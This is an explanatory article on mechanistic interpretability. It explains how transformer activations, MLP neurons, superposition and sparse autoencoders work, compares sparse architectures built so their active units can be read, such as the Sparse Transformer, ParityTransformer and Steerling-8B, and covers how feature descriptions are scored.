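# Reading the learned features of a small language model directly from its layer activations: methods and limits

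## Background: activations, neurons and features

A language model is a neural network that takes text as input and outputs a probability for every token (a word or a piece of a word) that could come next. In between, it computes many thousands of unlabeled numbers, called activations. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain a model's outputs in terms of its activations. The most direct method would be a readout, which lists the parts of the network that are active on a given word of a text and what each part stands for.

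For most models, such a list would have thousands of entries, many without a clear meaning. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) built a small model for which the list is short. They trained the five-layer model on TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories generated by GPT-4. Apart from one change inside each layer, it is an ordinary transformer, the type of network behind most current language models, so it can also illustrate how the parts of a transformer fit together.

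### One token's path through a transformer

One prompt from Korznikov and colleagues is "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to". Their model gives the next token "eat" a probability of 0.98. It computes this prediction at the last token, "to".

The first step is a table lookup. Every token in the vocabulary has its own embedding, here a vector of 256 numbers, and the embedding of "to" is the same in every sentence. This vector is the starting value of the residual stream, the running vector that each layer takes as input and adds its output to. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and the layers affect one another only through it. Each layer has two parts, attention and an MLP. After five layers the vector for "to" is therefore a plain sum:

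$$h_5 = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{5} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the embedding and the other ten terms are what the layers added. Layers only add to the stream, so a layer can cancel an earlier contribution only by adding its negative. The formula leaves out normalisation, which rescales the vector before each part. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that, for a fixed input, normalisation is little more than multiplication by a number.

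Without any layers, the network would predict the next token from the current token alone, so it could at best match the statistics of word pairs. It would predict "Obama" after "Barack", and after "to" it would predict whatever most often follows "to". The information that Jack is hungry has to come from earlier tokens, and attention is the only part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. Each attention layer in this model has eight heads that work in parallel. Each head computes a "query" from the vector of the current token, and a "key" and a "value" from the vector of every token up to and including the current one. The head takes the dot product of the query with each key, scales the resulting scores and applies a softmax, which turns them into positive weights that sum to one. It then adds up the values using those weights, multiplies the result by an output matrix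 and adds it to the residual stream of the current token. A head that put most of its weight on "hungry" would copy something about hunger into the vector for "to".

The MLP comes next, and it processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the final vector with a stored vector for each token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a score, called a logit, and a final softmax turns the logits into probabilities. Because the final vector is a sum, the logit of "eat" is also a sum (rescaling aside), with one direct contribution from each attention layer and each MLP. Early layers also affect the logit indirectly, since whatever they add becomes input to later layers.

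### Key vectors and value vectors

The same trick of splitting a sum works inside the MLP, and readouts depend on it. Let $x$ be the vector that enters the MLP. The MLP has $N$ hidden units, its neurons, and two weight matrices: $V_{\text{in}}$, with one row per neuron, and $V_{\text{out}}$, with one column per neuron. Write $k_i$ for the row that belongs to neuron $i$ and $v_i$ for its column. The activation of the neuron is

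$$a_i = \text{ReLU}(k_i \cdot x)$$

where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. To multiply $V_{\text{out}}$ by the list of activations is to add up its columns, each weighted by one activation:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} a_i\, v_i$$

If three neurons have activations 2, 0 and 0.5, the output is $2v_1 + 0.5v_3$, and the second neuron contributes nothing, whatever $v_2$ contains. Each neuron thus has a key vector, which decides when it fires, and a value vector, which it adds to the residual stream in proportion to its activation. (The keys and values of attention are a different thing under the same names. From here on the words refer to the MLP.)

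Sukhbaatar and others suggested in 2019 that an MLP resembles a memory made of keys and values. In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) built on this idea by examining what the neurons of a trained model store. They studied a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia text, with 4,096 neurons in each layer, and sampled ten neurons per layer. For each of these 160 neurons, they retrieved the 25 text prefixes that activated it most and asked graduate students to look for recurring patterns. The students found at least one pattern for every neuron. Most patterns in the lower layers were shallow, such as text ending with the word "substitutes", while more of those in the upper layers were about a topic, such as television shows.

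For the value vectors, Geva and colleagues checked whether the vocabulary token each one promotes most was also the next word of the text that activated the neuron most strongly. In one clear example, the value vector of a neuron in layer 15 promotes "part" most, and 92% of the 50 texts that activate the neuron most strongly continue with "part", as in "owing in large part". Across all value vectors, the match rate was close to zero in the first ten layers and rose to 3.5% in the later ones. That is thousands of times the rate for a random token, but the great majority of value vectors still can't be read this directly.

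The sum was also long. On a typical input, between 10% and 50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons were active, which gave roughly 400 to 2,000 terms. In at least 68% of cases, the token that the whole layer promoted most was not the top token of any single value vector in it, so the layer's output was a blend that no single neuron accounts for. In the Sparse Transformer, a rule called TopK keeps only the eight largest of a layer's 8,192 activations and sets the rest to zero, so the sum has at most eight terms.

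### Why the neurons of a dense model are hard to read

A model without such a rule is called dense. A long list of active neurons is hard to use because each neuron often has several meanings. Anthropic's *Decomposing language models into understandable components* describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (messages that web browsers send to servers) and Korean text. Someone who sees this neuron fire learns only that one of the four is probably present. Neurons like this are called polysemantic, and neurons that respond to one pattern are called monosemantic.

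Definitions of polysemanticity vary in strictness. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) calls a neuron polysemantic if it appears to activate in several contexts with distinct meanings. Barez and colleagues require that the neuron be strongly active on two distinct concepts and that changing its activation alter the model's behaviour with respect to both. A list of activating texts can establish only the first of these two conditions. The students in the 2020 experiment found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron, but this is weak evidence of polysemanticity because they could record a shallow pattern and a topical one for the same texts, and the two could be related. Researchers still disagree about how much of a problem polysemanticity is in practice, as the title of *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly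 as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) shows.

We look at neurons rather than the 256 coordinates of the residual stream because nothing in the network singles out those coordinates. If we rotated the whole stream, and adjusted every matrix that reads from or writes to it to match, the model would behave identically but have entirely different coordinates. In the MLP, the ReLU acts on each neuron separately, so a rotation there would change the computation. This makes training more likely to align meaningful patterns with single neurons, but doesn't guarantee it.

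### Superposition: three features in two dimensions

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons is the superposition hypothesis. Under this hypothesis, a network represents more features than a layer has dimensions by giving each feature a direction and letting the directions overlap. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that this can happen in very small networks, and the smallest interesting case can be worked out by hand.

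Take three features and a layer with two dimensions. Let the features point to the corners of an equilateral triangle around the origin:

$$w_1 = (1, 0), \quad w_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \quad w_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2}, -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

The dot product of any two of the three feature directions is $-\tfrac{1}{2}$. If only the first feature is present, at strength 1, the layer holds the vector $(1, 0)$. We read the features back by taking the dot product of this vector with each direction, which gives 1, $-\tfrac{1}{2}$ and $-\tfrac{1}{2}$. The two negative values are interference, which occurs because the directions overlap. A ReLU sets them to zero, leaving the correct strengths of 1, 0 and 0. Two dimensions can therefore hold three features without loss, as long as only one is present at a time.

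When the first two features are present together, the same procedure gives $\tfrac{1}{2}$, $\tfrac{1}{2}$ and 0, so it identifies the right features but at half their strength. When all three are present, their vectors cancel and the layer's activations are zero, just as when no feature is present. The scheme therefore works well only if features rarely coincide. If the features occur independently and each is present on 5% of inputs, two or more coincide on about 0.7% of inputs. That rises to half of all inputs if each is present half the time, which is too often for the scheme to be useful.

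If the two coordinates are neurons, the first takes the value 1 for feature one and $-\tfrac{1}{2}$ for each of the other two. The second is positive for feature two and negative for feature three. Neither neuron responds to only one feature, although the layer represents each feature with its own direction.

Elhage and colleagues found that such arrangements can arise in training. They trained networks to compress a list of artificial features into fewer dimensions and reconstruct it through a ReLU. With five features of unequal importance and two dimensions, the outcome depended on sparsity, the share of inputs on which a feature is absent. When the features were always present, the network kept the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. At 80% sparsity it kept four, in two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. A version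 without the ReLU never stored more features than it had dimensions. Larger spaces have room for far more features, because the number of directions that are almost at right angles can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

It is less certain that large language models also use superposition. The features in the toy models were artificial, and their designers said it was very unclear which results would carry over to real networks. Barez and colleagues still class superposition as a hypothesis. They cite a 2024 result by Lecomte and others in which polysemantic neurons arose even though there were enough neurons for every feature. Finding polysemantic neurons is therefore not enough to establish superposition, although superposition implies them.

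### Decoding with a second network

If features are overlapping directions that are rarely active, it should be possible to recover them with a second network that has many more units than the layer has dimensions and may use only a few at a time. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) is the standard tool. Let $y$ be the vector to decode, for instance the output of an MLP. In the TopK form that Korznikov and colleagues use, the SAE computes

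$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{dec}}\, \text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\, y + b_{\text{enc}}) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

and training adjusts the weights until $\hat{y}$ is close to $y$. (Earlier SAEs had no TopK step and paid a penalty for the total size of their activations instead.) The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ form a dictionary of directions, and the TopK step allows only a few of them into each reconstruction. Anthropic's *Towards monosemanticity* reports an early success of the approach, the decomposition of a layer with 512 neurons into more than 4,000 features.

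A transcoder has the same shape but a different task. It receives the MLP's input $x$ and has to predict the MLP's output:

$$\hat{y} = W_{\text{out}}\, \text{TopK}(W_{\text{in}}\, x + b_{\text{in}}) + b_{\text{out}}$$

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, 2024) presents the transcoder as a wider, sparsely active approximation of a dense MLP. An SAE reconstructs its own input, but a transcoder has to imitate the MLP's computation. The rows and columns of its weight matrices serve as key and value vectors, and its formula is the same as that of the Sparse Transformer's MLP except for the biases and the ReLU. The Sparse Transformer uses these units to compute its predictions, whereas a transcoder is fitted separately to a model that has already been trained.

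Neither tool is guaranteed to learn the right dictionary. Barez and colleagues report that two SAEs trained with only the random seed changed often share fewer than half of their features. Both may reconstruct the activations well, so good reconstruction alone cannot show which directions the model uses.

### Three senses of "feature"

Mack, Tou and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Interpretable Transformers with Parity Bottleneck Layers* that the literature uses "feature" for at least three things. A representational feature is a direction that a decoding tool such as an SAE returns. A computational feature is an active component on which the model's later computation causally depends. A conceptual feature is a property of the text itself, such as "is a noun".

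In the sentence about Jack, the conceptual feature might be that a character is hungry. The representational feature would be an SAE direction that activates strongly on texts about hunger, and the computational feature would be a component whose removal makes "eat" less likely. No two of these are necessarily the same object. A direction may track hunger accurately even if no later layer uses it. A component may strongly affect the prediction without matching anything a person could name. A property of the text may not have its own single direction or component.

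Validating a feature means checking that a direction in the activations matches a concept and that the model computes with it. Mack and colleagues object that the usual tests check only the match with a concept, and that researchers then tend to conclude that the model computes with the direction, which does not follow. In their own model, each MLP receives only what has passed through a sparse set of built-in units, so any pattern the MLP acts on must appear among those units. How well the units matched concepts depended on the test. When the task was to detect known properties of a text from a few units, the built-in units scored 0.802 and the better of two SAEs scored 0.786. When a language model had to tell from a written description where a unit fires, the built-in units scored 0.796 and the two SAEs scored 0.859 and 0.891.

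Reading a model from its activations requires finding out which units are active, what they stand for, and what the model does with them. In the Sparse Transformer, running the model is enough to show which neurons are active. On the token "to", at most eight are active in each of five layers, or forty out of 40,960 in total, and no second network is needed to find them. Learning what a neuron stands for requires evidence from many texts. Learning what the model does with it requires experiments that change the activations, because a neuron can be active and add its value vector to the stream without affecting the prediction. The list of active neurons also leaves out attention, which works in this model as in any other transformer. A neuron for hunger could appear in the list for "to" without any indication of how the information got there from "hungry".

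## Networks built so that their active units can be read

The readout for the token "to" in the Sparse Transformer has at most forty entries because a rule inside each MLP limits how many neurons can be active. Other designs put similar limits on the vector that enters the MLP, the output of the attention heads, or the final vector before the prediction. In all of these models, running the network is enough to produce a list of active units. The designs differ in how much of the computation the list covers and in the drawbacks of the limit.

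### The Sparse Transformer's MLP

In the Sparse Transformer, Korznikov and colleagues added TopK to the standard formula for the MLP:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = V_{\text{out}}\, \text{TopK}(\text{ReLU}(V_{\text{in}}\, x))$$

At most eight neurons are active in each layer, not exactly eight as they write, because ReLU is applied before the eight are selected. If only five of the 8,192 dot products are positive, only five neurons are active. This should be rare with so many candidates.

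Each layer here has 32 times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions, whereas a layer in an ordinary transformer typically has about four times as many. The extra width matters because each neuron is active on average on only about one token in a thousand. Individual rates vary widely. One neuron in the fourth layer was active on 0.45% of the tokens examined, and one in the fifth on only 0.01%, or 182 times in all. Because a layer uses only eight of its thousands of value vectors for each token, training can give each neuron a narrow role. The designers describe this as an inductive bias, meaning that the architecture favours such a solution without enforcing it.

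### A worked case with six neurons

The effect of the rule is easiest to see in a very small MLP, such as one with six neurons, a two-dimensional residual stream and $K = 2$. The table gives each neuron's key vector and its activation before TopK for two nearly identical inputs.

| Neuron | Key vector | Activation at $x = (2, 1)$ | Activation at $x = (2, 1.2)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
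| 2 | (0, 1) | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 3 | (0.5, 0.9) | 1.9 | 2.08 |
| 4 | (−1, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | (1, 0.5) | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 6 | (0, −1) | 0 | 0 |

For the first input, the two largest activations belong to neurons 5 and 1, so the readout is "neuron 5 at 2.5, neuron 1 at 2.0". Let the value vectors be $v_1 = (0, 1)$, $v_3 = (0, -1)$ and $v_5 = (1, 0)$. The output is then

$$2.5\,v_5 + 2.0\,v_1 = (2.5,\ 2.0)$$

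Neuron 3 missed selection by 0.1, so it adds nothing to the output. It also does not appear in the readout, which makes it indistinguishable there from neuron 4, whose key vector points away from the input.

For the second input, neuron 3 reaches 2.08 and takes the second place. Neuron 1 drops out of the readout even though its own activation is still 2.0. The output becomes

$$2.6\,v_5 + 2.08\,v_3 = (2.6,\ -2.08)$$

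A small change in the input has reversed the sign of the second coordinate. Whether a neuron is on the list therefore depends on how strongly the other neurons responded, as well as on how well it matches the input. The list can also be shorter than $K$. At $x = (-1, 0)$, only neuron 4 has a positive activation, so the list has one entry.

The readout fully accounts for what the MLP did, since the listed terms add up to the exact output, but it doesn't show everything the input contained. The pattern that neuron 3 responds to was present at $(2, 1)$. It remains in the residual stream because the MLP adds to $x$ without erasing it, so a later layer may still respond to it. A researcher could print the activations before TopK to find patterns that TopK left out, but that list would be about as long as a dense model's.

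### Training and dead neurons

Korznikov and colleagues trained the model from scratch on TinyStories text for 300,000 steps. Each step used 64 passages of 256 tokens, for a total of about 4.9 billion tokens. The training data has no concept labels, so whatever the neurons respond to is a by-product of learning to predict the stories.

A neuron that TopK doesn't select has no effect on the prediction, so the training signal can't improve it. If its key vector starts in a poor direction, TopK may never select it. Researchers call such neurons dead, and they are a familiar problem in SAEs. The training program therefore gave new random weights, every 1,000 steps, to any neuron that was active on fewer than five tokens in a million. This method, called resampling, also comes from SAE practice.

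Resampling did not revive every neuron. After training, the designers counted a neuron as dead if it was active on fewer than one in a million validation tokens. In the main model, 3.5% of neurons were dead, or roughly 1,400 of the 40,960. When they doubled the width and kept $K = 8$, the share rose to 22.9%. They settled on 8,192 neurons per layer because it was the sparsest setting with a dead-neuron rate they considered acceptably low.

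### How width makes up for sparsity

A limit of eight neurons restricts what an MLP can compute, so one would expect worse predictions. To measure the effect, Korznikov and colleagues trained 35 models with the same random seed and the same order of data. They used seven widths, from 256 to 16,384 neurons per layer, and five settings of $K$: 8, 16, 32, 64 and no limit. They then fitted a formula to the validation loss, which measures how badly a model predicts unseen text:

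$$L = 1.696 \cdot M^{-0.038} \cdot K^{-0.015}$$

Here $M$ is the number of neurons per layer divided by 256. For the main model, with $M = 32$ and $K = 8$, the formula gives a loss of 1.44, and the measured loss was 1.466. Across the 35 models, the formula accounts for about 94% of the variation in loss.

Both exponents are small. Doubling the width lowers the loss by 2.6%, and doubling the number of active neurons lowers it by 1%. Width can therefore make up for sparsity. If $K$ falls from 64 to 8, keeping the loss constant requires

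$$8^{0.015/0.038} \approx 2.3$$

times as many neurons. Allowing for the uncertainty in the two exponents, the factor is somewhere between 1.9 and 3.

This is thin evidence for the designers' inference that larger language models could be highly sparse without predicting worse. All 35 models have five layers and were trained on the same simple stories. The formula also has no lower bound on loss, so it must fail at some width, because no model can predict text perfectly. And the comparison with no limit is less favourable than the one between 64 and 8. The main model, which is sparse, needed 8,192 neurons per layer to match the loss of a dense model with 1,024, eight times the width.

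That width requires more computation as well as more memory. The model has to compute all 8,192 dot products before TopK can pick the largest, so only the second half of the MLP can save computation by skipping the zeros. Korznikov and colleagues point to mixture-of-experts models, which widen their MLPs by 8 to 64 times without a proportional rise in computation. Those models divide the MLP into blocks, and a small router chooses which blocks to run, so they never compute the dot products for most of their neurons. The Sparse Transformer would need a similar method to get the same saving.

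### Earlier attempts: soft sparsity and codebooks

The idea of changing a network's design to make its neurons readable is older than the Sparse Transformer. In Anthropic's *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) replaced the usual activation function with one they named SoLU. It multiplies each neuron's dot product $z_i$ by a softmax weight:

$$\text{SoLU}(z)_i = z_i \cdot \text{softmax}(z)_i$$

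The function shrinks large values proportionally less than small ones. Applied to the six dot products of the worked case at $(2, 1)$, it gives about 0.50, 0.09, 0.43, −0.01, 1.03 and −0.01. Neuron 5 now stands out more, but neuron 3 still contributes almost as much as neuron 1. This is soft sparsity, in which most activations are small but none is zero, so every neuron still contributes.

In blinded tests, SoLU raised the share of neurons that people could readily understand, with little or no loss of performance. But Anthropic found evidence that SoLU may make some features easier to read by "hiding" others. A neuron can respond strongly to one pattern and weakly to several more, so someone who looks only at the strong responses will mistake it for monosemantic, even though later layers can still use the weak ones. A hard limit sets the contribution of every unselected neuron to exactly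 zero, so these neurons can't hide features in weak responses, but selected neurons still can because their activations may be weak.

Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, introduced a hard limit of a different kind. They gave a layer a "codebook", a large set of learned vectors known as codes. Let $a$ be the layer's activation vector. The network finds the $k$ codes whose directions are most similar to $a$ and replaces $a$ with their sum:

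$$a \;\rightarrow\; \sum_{i \in S} c_i$$

where $S$ is the set of selected codes. Each selected code enters the sum at full strength, so a code is either on or off. The readout is a plain list of codes without any strengths, and a weak activation cannot carry information unnoticed.

Tamkin and colleagues inserted codebooks into existing models and continued training. They could put a codebook after an MLP or on each attention head, so this early design could list what an attention head writes to the residual stream, which the Sparse Transformer's readout cannot. The effect on loss depended on the model and the placement. In a one-layer TinyStories model, eight codes per attention head raised the loss from 1.57 to 1.66, while 100 codes on the MLP left it at 1.57. In a 24-layer model with 410 million parameters, trained on Wikipedia articles, eight codes per head raised the loss from 2.41 to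 2.74, slightly worse than the 2.72 of an ordinary model with 160 million parameters. With 100 codes on each MLP, the 410-million-parameter model had a loss of 3.03.

Even a complete list of the codes active on one word can mislead. In the TinyStories model, a code for fighting and violence could be active on the word "the" but not on "quarrel" beside it. Tamkin and colleagues suspect that the network stores some information at neighbouring tokens and retrieves it later through attention. If so, a reader who checks only "quarrel" would wrongly conclude that the model had not represented the fight.

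The architecture in *TopK Language Models* (2025) is more similar to the Sparse Transformer. It applies TopK to the hidden states of chosen layers and needs no codebook. With a moderate increase in size, it predicts about as well as an ordinary model.

### The ParityTransformer: fixed directions before each MLP

Wide dictionaries add many parameters to larger models because every feature in every layer needs its own stored vector. Mack and colleagues calculate that adding an ordinary TopK dictionary to each layer of a model with 1.3 billion parameters would bring it to 4.5 billion, and a larger dictionary would bring it to 14.2 billion. Their ParityTransformer avoids this growth by computing each feature's direction from the feature's number instead of storing a dictionary.

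The computation starts by writing the feature's number in binary. Each coordinate of the direction has a fixed mask that selects some of the binary digits. The coordinate is $+1/\sqrt{d}$ if the selected digits contain an even number of ones and $-1/\sqrt{d}$ if they contain an odd number, where $d$ is the width of the residual stream. Feature 5, for example, is 101 in binary. A coordinate whose mask selects the first and third digits is positive because both are ones, while a coordinate whose mask selects the first and second digits is negative because only one of them is.

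With suitably chosen masks, any two directions are almost at right angles. Their dot product is never larger in size than

$$\frac{2}{\sqrt{d}} + \frac{1}{d}$$

which is about 0.04 for the 1.3-billion-parameter model, where $d$ is 2,048. In the triangle example of superposition, the directions overlapped by 0.5, so interference here is much weaker.

A bottleneck built from these directions sits before every MLP. It selects the features that best match the incoming vector and passes only their weighted sum to the MLP. To save time, it searches in two stages. It first picks 16 of the stream's $d$ coordinates, which also serve as features, and then picks 32 of roughly 32,000 computed directions, considering only those linked to the first 16. That makes 48 active features per layer, or 1,152 per token across the 24 layers of the larger model. This is a small fraction of what is inside the model,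 but still too much to take in at a glance. The two-stage search can also miss a feature that matches the input well, because the second stage considers only directions linked to the coordinates chosen in the first.

The directions are fixed in advance, and nothing ties any one of them to a particular concept. Mack and colleagues hypothesize that any set of nearly perpendicular directions will come to carry interpretable features if the network has to pass its information through a few of them at a time. Dead features were a problem here as well, and up to 90% of features died in early experiments. Rescaling each feature's score by its own running average and spread eliminated the problem.

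The resulting guarantee covers the MLP's input, while the Sparse Transformer's covers the MLP's output. (The bottleneck also rescales its output to the length of the original vector, so the MLP may receive that length as one extra number.) The MLP behind the bottleneck is dense, and the list of active features does not show how it combines 48 features into an output. In the Sparse Transformer, the output is a short sum of known vectors, but the input that activated those neurons is a dense vector of 256 numbers.

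### Steerling-8B: concepts just before the output

The largest of these models has eight billion parameters and leaves its layers as dense as any other transformer's. Guide Labs' *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* describes Steerling-8B, which learned to fill in masked tokens rather than always predict the next one. Its readable part is a single module between the last of its 32 layers and the output. The module splits the final vector $h$ into three parts:

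$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon$$

The first part, $\hat{k}$, is a weighted sum of vectors for 33,732 known concepts. Guide Labs built a system that tagged the training text with these concepts and trained the model to detect them, so each has a name from the start. The second part, $\hat{u}$, is a weighted sum over 101,196 discovered concepts, which the model learned without labels. The residual $\varepsilon$ is everything the other two parts fail to capture, and it has no interpretation.

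Guide Labs names the discovered concepts afterwards. In *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026), the company looks up which vocabulary tokens each concept promotes most and labels the concept if those tokens share a theme. One concept promotes British spellings, and another promotes broken Unicode, the garbled characters that appear when software decodes text incorrectly.

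Each logit is a dot product with $h$, so it splits into the same three parts. When a user asked whether to put all their savings into one stock, the concepts that contributed most to one passage of the answer included "Risk and Danger" and "Investing and Capital Markets". The three parts would add up to $h$ even if the concepts were useless, because $\varepsilon$ is defined as whatever remains, so the exact split doesn't show how much of the prediction goes through the concepts. Guide Labs measured this by adding up the sizes of the three contributions to each logit, and found that known and discovered concepts together made up 0.876 of the total, with the rest coming from the unread residual.

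Guide Labs also tested a model with about 1.5 billion parameters and no residual, so that all of its prediction ran through concepts. This model performed worse. Its accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a text, levelled off at about 0.31, compared with 0.36 for the version with the residual. The company therefore kept the residual. Some of what good prediction requires evidently did not fit into nearly 135,000 concepts, at least with this way of training them.

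### What the designs cost in training

In their most direct measurement of the extra computation their design requires, Mack and colleagues trained ordinary models until they reached nearly the same loss. The smaller ParityTransformer, with about 200 million parameters, needed 20 billion tokens of text, 9.4 times the 2.13 billion an ordinary model needed. At 1.3 billion parameters the ratio was 6.7. They summarise the overhead as 5 to 10 times more tokens. Each token also took 1.2 to 2.1 times as long to process.

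Together these factors give their estimate that a ParityTransformer of 1.3 billion parameters costs 8 to 14 times as much to train as a dense model of similar ability. The lower end looks more realistic. The slowdowns measured at that size were 1.22 and 1.55, which with 6.7 times the tokens gives a factor of 8 to 10. The upper figure requires the slowdown of 2.1 from the smaller model. The larger training run cost only about $640, but the same factor would be a serious obstacle for a company training a leading model. The token ratio fell as the model grew, but two sizes are too few to show that it would keep falling.

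Making the weights sparse instead of the activations, as in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), takes far more computation, an estimated 100 to 1,000 times as much as dense training. At the other end of the range, Steerling-8B's concept module accounts for 4% of its parameters, and Guide Labs reports average benchmark results within about 10% of those of open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation. This design also constrains the network least, because it doesn't restrict what the layers below the module compute. These projects used different data and measures, so their losses in efficiency can't be ranked precisely, but a small loss may simply mean that less of the model is readable.

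### What the lists leave out

The guarantees apply to different places in the network, and none of them covers a whole model.

| Design | Active units per token | What the list determines exactly | What remains dense or unread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse Transformer | At most 8 neurons in each of 5 layers | The output of each MLP | Attention and the residual stream |
| Codebook features | $k$ codes per codebook, for example 8 per attention head | The output of each part that has a codebook | Attention weights, the residual stream and any part without a codebook |
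| ParityTransformer (two stages) | 48 features in each layer | The input of each MLP, apart from its length | The MLP's own neurons, attention and the residual stream |
| Steerling-8B | Known and discovered concepts at one point in the network | The concepts' share of each logit | The residual part and all 32 layers |

In the Sparse Transformer, a token's final vector is the sum of its embedding, five attention outputs and five MLP outputs. The readout breaks down only the MLP outputs. The embedding and attention outputs are dense vectors that contribute to the logits just as directly. An attention head could therefore carry information about hunger from "hungry" to "to" and raise the logit of "eat" without activating a listed neuron.

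Nobody has yet closed this gap convincingly. Mack and colleagues put their bottleneck in front of attention and got a similar loss, but the features were harder to interpret, so they used the bottleneck only for the MLPs. They suggest that sparse features may suit how an MLP works, and that researchers know less about how to break down attention. *Self-Ablating Transformers* describes small TinyStories models in which only the strongest attention units and neurons can be active. These models had more specialised neurons and more localised circuits but were less sparse overall.

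The other limit is that a unit can have more than one meaning. TopK restricts how many neurons are active but not what activates them, so one neuron can respond to two unrelated patterns that never occur on the same token. Features in the ParityTransformer can have positive or negative activations, and Mack and colleagues found that the two signs of one feature usually stand for unrelated things. They now count each sign as a separate feature. In Steerling-8B, the names of the known concepts come with the training data, but a concept vector can still encode more than its name suggests. Guide Labs gives the hypothetical case of a "sports" concept that also encodes information about gender, and says that its guarantee does not make every neuron or attention head understandable.

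Korznikov and colleagues distinguish what follows from their model's design from what needs empirical support. The design makes the MLP's output a sum of a few known vectors. They also claim that the neurons behind those vectors have single, describable meanings, and they support this with tests such as the AutoInterp score, which was 0.866 for the Sparse Transformer and 0.605 for a dense model with the same loss.

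## Describing a unit from the text that activates it

The Sparse Transformer's readout identifies neurons by number, as in "neuron 3125 in the third layer, at 0.23". Such an entry is exact but useless to a reader who doesn't know what neuron 3125 responds to. The usual way to find out is to collect passages on which the neuron fires, describe what they have in common, and test whether the description predicts where it fires in new text.

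### From a corpus to a label

The first step is to run the model on a large body of text and record when each neuron is active and how strongly. The counts and rates that Korznikov and colleagues give for individual neurons imply a record of about 2.5 million tokens. Neuron 3125 was active on 774 of them. A neuron active on one token in a million would appear only two or three times in such a record, too few to support a description.

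The next step is to choose examples and put them on one page, called an activation dashboard. The dashboards for the Sparse Transformer show four passages in which a neuron is near its peak activation, four at about half the peak and four at about a tenth. Near the peak, neuron 3125 fires on "lesson" in phrases such as "learned a hard lesson", and at half the peak it still fires on "lesson". At a tenth, it fires on "that" in two of the four examples, as in "She learned that".

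A person or an AI then writes a short description of the pattern. The AI can be a language model that sees the examples once, or an agent that tries further texts before it settles on a label. Korznikov and colleagues, for example, describe neuron 3125 as detecting a moral or a lesson learned. A typical machine-written label on Neuronpedia, a public website of dashboards, is "instances of the word 'par'", which GPT-4o-mini wrote for one unit of an SAE for Pythia-70M, a small language model. The page lists no score for this label, so a visitor can't tell how well it predicts the unit's activity.

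The last step is to compute such a score on text that the writer of the description has not seen. Otherwise, a description could score well by listing the examples.

### Three ways to test a description

In the automated version of the test, called AutoInterp, a language model acts as the judge. It receives the description and some held-out text, but not the activations. Three common scoring methods require increasingly detailed predictions.

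| Method | What the judge sees besides the description | What the judge predicts | Result of pure guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | A whole passage | Whether the unit fires anywhere in it | 0.5, if half the passages are active |
| Fuzzing | A passage with some tokens marked | Whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate the unit | 0.5, if half the markings are correct |
| Simulation | A passage, token by token | How strongly the unit fires on each token | A correlation of about 0 |

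Suppose neuron 3125 fires only on "lesson" in the sentence "They learned a lesson that day". In detection, the judge is right if it answers "active", even if it thinks the neuron fires on "learned". Fuzzing catches that mistake by marking "learned" and asking whether the marking is correct. The judge should say no, but with a vague description it may say yes.

In simulation, the judge might predict a strength of 6 for "learned", 10 for "lesson" and 0 for the other four words. The score is the correlation between these predictions and the real activations, here 0.83. The prediction for "learned" lowers the score even though the judge put the peak in the right place. Simulation is therefore the most demanding of the three methods, and it also takes the most work because the judge must predict a number for every token. It was the first of the three to be used. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders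 for Interpretability* (2025) recounts that researchers began by having a language model simulate neurons and later applied the method to SAEs.

All three methods test the writer, the judge and the unit together. A low score can mean that the unit has no single meaning, that the writer missed a simple pattern, or that the judge misunderstood a good description.

### The Sparse Transformer's scores

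Korznikov and colleagues used a form of detection. They drew 100 neurons at random, and GPT-4o-mini described each one from the passages that activated it most strongly. The same model then used only that description to classify 20 held-out passages, ten that activated the neuron and ten that did not. The AutoInterp score is the average share of correct answers.

| Model | Neurons per layer | AutoInterp score | 95% interval |
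|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | – | 0.500 | – |
| Dense, smallest | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Dense, equal loss | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, equal width | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse Transformer | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

On average, the judge classified about 17 of 20 passages correctly for a Sparse Transformer neuron and 12 of 20 for a neuron of the dense model with equal loss. Korznikov and colleagues call this a 43% improvement, based on the ratio of the two scores. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5, so the margin above 0.5 is more informative. That margin is 0.366 for the sparse model and 0.105 for the dense one, a ratio of about 3.5.

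Most of the gain in score comes from the sparsity that TopK imposes. Widening the model from 1,024 to 8,192 neurons without TopK raised the score by 0.06, and adding TopK at the same width raised it by another 0.20.

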